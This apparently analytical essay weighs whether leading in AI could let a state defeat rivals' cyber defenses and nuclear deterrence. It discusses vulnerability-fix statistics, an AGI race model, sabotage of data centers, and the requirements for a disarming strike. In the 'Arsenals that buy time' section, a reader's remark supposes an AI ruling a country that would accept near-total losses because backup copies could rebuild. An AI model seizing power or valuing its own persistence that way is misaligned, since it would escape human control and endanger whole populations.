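| Reported to the software's maintainers, not yet fixed | 2,096 | 8% |
| Fixed | 202 | 0.8% |

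These figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that two months later the number of fixes had risen only to 217. At that pace, maintainers would need more than twenty years to fix the 2,096 flaws already reported to them.

Flaws are probably being fixed faster than the ledger shows. Anthropic did not update it from May until around the start of September, and companies may fix their own software without reporting it there. The 271 Firefox flaws outnumber all the fixes in the count, so either most of them are still open or the count leaves out many repairs. Some findings may be false alarms or too minor to matter, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245 by September. Even so, the gap between flaws found and flaws fixed is large enough to suggest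 that finding flaws is no longer the main obstacle to defense.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is fixed as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, someone has to confirm the flaw, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. If defenders find all 100 flaws in a program but fix only 10 before attackers find the rest, the attackers have 90 openings. AI can help with repairs too, but a hospital or a water company may still wait months to install them.

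*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that better defensive tools help only the organizations that invest in them, and some are slow to do so. A country could therefore lead the world in AI and still have many vulnerable organizations. In the mathematical model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an attacker's AI can both strengthen the attack and make existing defenses less effective. The second effect grows with the amount the defender has invested in defensive AI, so a well-funded defender may get less protection than it expects.

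Restricting a model protects people only until someone else releases a comparable one. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer cannot take it back, and users can often remove its safeguards. If open-weight models match the restricted ones at hacking before defenders can install security patches, defenders lose much of the benefit of having access first.

This evidence supports the view that weaker actors will keep finding ways into stronger actors' systems, but we can infer little from it about whether they could deter a great power. Even Stuxnet only delayed Iran's enrichment program. A weak state would have to threaten much greater damage and convince its rival that the threat was real without revealing how to block it.

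### A race without a second strike

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the loser has no way to retaliate. Two countries are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy it pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AI does what its makers intend, and the country wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise the AI causes a catastrophe that costs each country *D*. If all goes well, the follower gets a share *S* of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

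- Leader: (1 − *S*) × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*
- Follower: *S* × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D*

The catastrophe term is the same for both, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*) × *π*)

Suppose deployment costs 1, the AI has a 50 percent chance of working as intended, and each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The follower gets none of the prize. A country would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if the prize is worth more than 102. If it is worth 50, the leader can expect to lose 26 and the follower 50, so both countries race, although both would do better if neither deployed. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region." Making the catastrophe ten times worse widens this range without making either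 country more willing to wait.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that decides against a first strike survives, so it compares attacking with staying at peace. With the same numbers, it would attack only for a prize worth more than 102, and a more destructive war would raise that threshold.

The model assumes the follower ends up with almost nothing, because AGI would give the leader complete dominance. If the two countries shared the prize equally, neither would have a reason to go first. But a smaller share for the follower makes little difference in the example, where giving it a quarter of the prize only raises the threshold from 2 to 4.

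The result therefore also depends heavily on the assumption that if one country waits, the other will deploy anyway. Tan makes this point when discussing a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In that model, countries choose whether to race, and they can settle on mutual restraint if the danger is greater than the advantage of going first.

The follower's nuclear weapons would also change the result. Suppose a leader whose AI worked tried to dominate the follower and faced a 10 percent chance of losing 500 to retaliation. The expected loss of 50 would raise the threshold for racing from 2 to 52. Tan's model helps show how dangerous a race could be if AI removed the threat of retaliation, but Tan assumes that AI would remove it, so the model is not evidence that it would.

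### Stopping the leader early

A country that is falling behind could also try to sabotage the leader's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to do this, or threaten to, and call the result mutual assured AI malfunction. As Delaney explains the proposal, China might respond to an American bid for superintelligence with cyberattacks on data centers, and later perhaps with missiles. Because these attacks would aim to prevent the United States from gaining the advantage, they would be closer to the Israeli strikes on Iraqi and Syrian reactors than to nuclear retaliation.

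Sabotage could work because AI chips are concentrated in a few large data centers that are hard to hide. But AI improves gradually, so no single event makes it clear when a rival should act, as a missile launch would. China might also prefer copying American advances to sabotaging them, or fear that an attack would start a war.

Delaney estimated about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If it did, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that several uncertain steps would all have to happen for sabotage to restrain a leader as reliably as a second-strike force does.

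### What would count as evidence

The case for domination would be much stronger if leads in AI started to grow once AI did most of the research. pimpale thinks current methods would take months or years to get from human-level AI to something far beyond it, which would let several projects advance together. The leader would also have to turn better models into working weapons, which takes factories, physical tests and training. Military exercises could measure how much a short lead is worth. It would be worth a great deal if teams using the best model regularly broke into networks defended by a model six months older, and rarely failed to defend their own networks against that older model.

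Other findings would suggest that AI helps weaker actors. Open-weight models might keep matching restricted ones on hacking tests before defenders had installed patches. A small group might do serious damage with a model well behind the frontier, or defenses against engineered pathogens might lag even in the country with the best AI. To show that AI equalizes power between states, though, researchers would need a case in which a strong state gave up something important because it feared such an attack.

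If AI is better understood as a general capability, its effects should vary by field. A leader might secure its software but remain vulnerable to pathogens, and gain most of its influence from faster economic growth. The outcomes of disputes between states would then depend more on their overall wealth and military strength than on the quality of their best AI model.

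## Whether an AI leader could defeat nuclear deterrence

However capable its AI becomes, a state that wants to dominate its rivals still has to deal with their existing nuclear weapons. Russia and China could destroy American cities today without AI, and North Korea probably could too. The state leading in AI could ignore that danger only if AI helped it destroy the weapons before launch, intercept them, or get its way without provoking their use.

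### Six requirements

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) says that an attacker would have to meet six requirements at once to disarm a nuclear rival. The paper argues that these requirements have protected deterrence because they are too expensive to meet, not because they are physically impossible.

| Requirement | What exists now | What AI might make affordable |
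|---|---|---|
| Stop the rival from launching on warning | Submarine missiles that can arrive in about 10 minutes | Cyberattacks that delay or confuse the warning |
| Find and destroy its submarines | Sonar, which AI improves modestly | Radar and laser satellites, with underwater drones to follow what they find |
| Find and destroy its mobile launchers | Satellites, and AI that sorts their pictures faster | Near-constant radar coverage |
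| Destroy its silos | Accurate missiles, tested a few at a time | Average errors of a few meters |
| Intercept the missiles that survive | 44 American interceptors, with 12 hits in about 20 tests | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons | No use in war since 1945 | Small warheads that kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions |

Most of what the attacker lacks is hardware, so the argument depends on how much hardware costs. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. In one example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a missile shield is a bad investment. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, and a rival without such AI still paid $1 million per missile, the shield would become a good investment.

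That example, however, requires a hundredfold cut in the cost of interceptors. A tenfold cut would only bring an interceptor's cost down to that of a missile, and the leader would still have to fire several at each warhead and decoy. The cost ratio also wouldn't change if both sides had equally good AI, so the argument applies only if one side has a large lead.

There is little evidence that AI could cut launch costs even tenfold. Pimpale examined the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration, legal work and sales another 21 to 22 percent. AI could do much of this work. But even if it made all of it free, building and launching rockets would still cost 31 to 51 percent of what the companies spend now, so their total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold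 cut, AI would also have to reduce the cost of building and launching by about 70 to 80 percent.

AI may be able to make satellites somewhat cheaper. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth only a few thousand. But a program that builds thousands of identical satellites already spreads its research costs across all of them, which leaves less for AI to save.

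If the tenfold cut did happen, it would change what a rich state could attempt. In a longer blog post, the same author, writing as pimpale, imagined about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. If the Congressional Budget Office's design for Golden Dome were scaled up to that size, it could engage about 130 missiles launched together and would cost roughly $9.5 trillion over 20 years. At a tenth of the price, it would cost just under $50 billion a year, which the United States could afford. Russia could launch far more than 130 missiles, so the shield would help only after a first strike had destroyed most of them, which is how the blog post proposes to use it.

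### Can AI make the oceans transparent?

Submarines are probably the hardest target. In some conditions a moving submarine leaves a faint wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Lasers in orbit might detect a submarine within about 200 meters of the surface, but only in clear weather. Pimpale accepts that satellites would only glimpse submarines, so underwater drones would have to trail them.

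Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined whether quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI could make submarines easier to find. The only combination that offered a real improvement was using AI to process the sounds that sonar picks up, and the gain was incremental. Sanchez concluded that none of these technologies was a meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are hard to find today. Bruce Jones and David Victor similarly concluded in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now.

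An article from City St George's, University of London, is much more confident that submarines can be found. It predicts that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar in the last century. AI would combine signals from ships, aircraft, drones and seabed cables to locate submarines in real time. Nobody has shown that such a network can work across an ocean, and the drones it needs are arriving slowly. According to *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), Boeing's Orca, a very large underwater drone for the US Navy, is about five years late. The more advanced Manta Ray is about a decade from service.

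pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day tasks on its own in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the best models were already often finishing software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. If software keeps improving faster than shipyards do, the country with the best AI may not be the first to have the hardware. Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that China could easily end up ahead in fielding new undersea systems, because it has more industrial capacity and is more willing to deploy imperfect systems.

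### Why near certainty is hard to get

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, they argued that an attacker needs to be almost sure of finding all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could make the attack a disaster.

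Defeating deterrence is harder because the attacker must meet several requirements at once. Suppose each of the five military requirements has a 99 percent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all five succeed is then about 95 percent, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of retaliation. That would still have deterred the large state in the earlier example, which would attack its neighbor only if the chance were below 4 percent. This calculation understates the attacker's chances a little, because a good missile defense could make up for failures elsewhere.

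The attacker also could not test its plan on the real target. Testing malicious software on a rival's nuclear command network might look like the start of a war, so the attacker would have to practice on a model of the network built from incomplete knowledge. Nobody can rehearse a whole first strike either. The political scientist James Fearon wrote in the Perry World House collection that he could not see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate such a strike's chance of success.

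Lalwani asked what a president would do if an AI system gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete confidence. The president might place some trust in the system if it had a long record of correct predictions, such as repeatedly finding American submarines in exercises. But the president would still have to worry that China had prepared a trick that the American crews hadn't thought of.

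Many such tricks are cheap. A state can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster, or play submarine recordings underwater. It can also choose routes at random, since, as Fearon pointed out, no AI can predict a coin toss made in private. Fearon relayed another scholar's suggestion that Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no enemy submarine could follow them. A state that feared a perfect missile shield could deliver weapons by other means, such as Russia's nuclear torpedo or bombs smuggled into the AI leader's cities in advance. Smuggled bombs would be a terrible way to preserve deterrence, because their owner could lose control of them and their discovery could start a war.

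Other countermeasures take much longer. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) pointed out that the first of America's new missile submarines, begun in 2020, is due in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. All three have worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They doubted that the United States could always repair its existing systems as fast as AI found weaknesses in them. They suggested preparing many different ways to retaliate, but recognized that this could set off an arms race.

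Rivals could adapt to some threats much faster than others. Nets and decoys could protect mobile launchers within months, but a state that found its submarines were too noisy might stay vulnerable for years. Winter-Levy therefore thinks the outcome depends on whether the leader can turn better AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. A very rapid improvement in AI could leave them exposed for a time, though the leader would also need time to test its new weapons and train people to use them.

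Command networks are the most uncertain target, because outsiders know little about their weaknesses and AI is already good at finding flaws in software. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack might delay retaliation and give the attacker more time to hunt for hidden weapons, but would probably not prevent it. The American command system alone has more than 150 parts, and states use several separate networks. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Fearon added that a disabled network can recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons themselves.

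### Arsenals that buy time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a blog essay, takes a position between these two. It accepts that a first strike would initially be too uncertain for a leader to risk, even with a large technological lead, but argues that this uncertainty only gives the weaker state time. A state with good AI of its own can use that time to build forces that are safer from attack, which gives it more time, while a state without AI falls further behind until its weapons no longer protect it.

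On this view, the leader's rivals have very different prospects:

- **China** would probably stay safe from the United States. It has fewer warheads than Russia, but its own AI industry could help it improve its forces and would keep the American lead from growing too large.
- **Russia** has a huge and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay expects its economy and conventional forces to become obsolete, leaving it with little influence except the threat of nuclear war.
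- **Smaller nuclear powers** have fewer weapons for a leader to find or intercept, and most depend more on trade with larger states.

The distinction between China and Russia is persuasive if AI becomes necessary for building countermeasures. But Russia might get help from China and can download open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese and only months behind the frontier. Many of the cheap countermeasures also don't require AI.

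The essay compares Russia's prospects with the fall of the Soviet Union, which an expensive arms race helped cause. The Soviet collapse shows that a nuclear arsenal can't save a government from economic failure, but not that the winner of an arms race gains control of the loser. Russia kept its weapons, and the United States never governed it or dictated its later policy.

The smaller nuclear powers are more exposed to a disarming strike, but economic weakness has not made them obedient. Winter-Levy noted that the United States and South Korea have far larger economies than North Korea but little power to make it give up anything it cares about. Alliances also help some small arsenals deter attacks. pimpale observed that if China attacked the United States, it might have to disarm Britain and France at the same time.

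A reader of the essay noted that deterrence also depends on how much the attacker minds the damage. An AI that ruled a country might accept the loss of nearly everything if backup copies could rebuild afterward. The essay's author replied that human leaders might also become more willing to risk their citizens' lives if their factories and armies no longer needed workers. Such willingness would lower *D* in the inequality *p* × *D* > *G*, so a small arsenal would deter less even if every weapon in it were safe.

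### Pressure below the nuclear threshold

A leader could leave its rivals' arsenals alone and make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. Strategists call this salami slicing. In the essay's example, the United States uses its AI-driven wealth to build overwhelming conventional forces, while propaganda persuades China's elite that a war over Taiwan would be hopeless. Cyberattacks that nobody could firmly trace might also slow a rival's industry and weapons research, leaving it weaker when the next demand came.

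An AI leader could more plausibly defeat deterrence through a series of small demands than through a disarming strike, because nuclear weapons have never been good at preventing small losses. But the leader would not know which demand would start a nuclear war, and the risk would grow with each one. If each of twenty demands carried a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, the series would carry a risk of about 18 percent.

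The weaker state can also turn to brinkmanship, and may win if it cares more about the outcome, as Fearon noted. Gradual pressure might therefore gain concessions on trade or disputed territory, but it would become far more dangerous once a government thought its own survival was at stake.

AI might help the state leading in AI judge how far it could push a rival, or persuade that rival to give in. According to the essay, AI persuasion will probably work well on people who have no help, but less well on leaders with trustworthy AI advisers of their own. This is another reason to expect states with good AI to hold out longer.

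### When fear of disarmament is enough

Nuclear states may respond to the possibility of a disarming strike long before anyone can carry one out. Pimpale expects them to build more weapons, give themselves less time to decide, rely more on launching on warning, and threaten one another's satellites and chip supplies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

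Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 5 percent chance each year of a serious false alarm, and its leaders would launch in response to one alarm in 50. The risk of an accidental war is then 0.1 percent a year, or about 2 percent over 20 years. If fear of a first strike makes them launch in response to one alarm in ten, the 20-year risk rises to nearly 10 percent. Letting junior officers order a launch, or cutting radio contact with mobile launchers to keep them hidden, would add further risks of accident.

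AI could also reduce false alarms. Early-warning systems already use some automation to detect and track missiles, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says better AI could help officers check what they see. But leaders may trust a faster answer too much. Several governments have promised to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they haven't agreed on what this means and have no way to hold one another to it.

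A state that expected to lose its deterrent might also start a preventive war. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warned in the Perry World House collection that the pressure to strike could become overwhelming if a rival seemed close to having an AI that could neutralize a nuclear arsenal. Governments had years during the Cold War to develop ways of managing such fears, but Brundage thinks AI could change the situation within weeks or months.

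Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the AI race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end the rival's AI program, and the United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons. But they note that Kennedy risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that clear evidence of very rapid AI progress would make a similar gamble more likely. Taiwan makes much of the world's advanced chips, so fear of losing the AI race could also worsen the dispute over the island, which might lead to war anyway.

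A treaty could limit interceptors, surveillance satellites or the use of AI in weapons research. Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign one, since only the weaker side would seem to gain. But the leader would also benefit, because it would no longer face a frightened rival ready to launch at the first alarm. Both superpowers saw enough benefit in limits on missile defenses to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

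### Signs that deterrence is weakening

Several developments would make the case for a disarming strike much stronger than it is now:

- **Falling prices in one country.** If the leader's satellites, interceptors and underwater drones became about ten times cheaper within a few years and its rivals' weapons did not, the central forecast in Pimpale's argument would be coming true.
- **Large new networks.** A disarming strike would probably need many radar satellites, thousands of orbiting interceptors and fleets of long-range underwater drones. Rivals could watch the leader build them and would have time to respond. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of one radar constellation in 2028.
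- **Successful hunts.** The leader's forces might regularly find all of their own submarines and mobile launchers in exercises, even when the crews used decoys and chose their routes at random.
- **Nervous behavior by rivals.** They might keep more submarines at sea, move launchers out of their garrisons in peacetime, or adopt launch on warning. This would be weaker evidence, because it could reflect exaggerated fears or an ordinary crisis.

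The most dangerous improvement might be one that other states don't notice. The United States already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Winter-Levy warned that if AI suddenly became much better at finding launchers in that material, other states might not know that they needed to hide their launchers better. In late 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they expected any country that made one to keep it secret.
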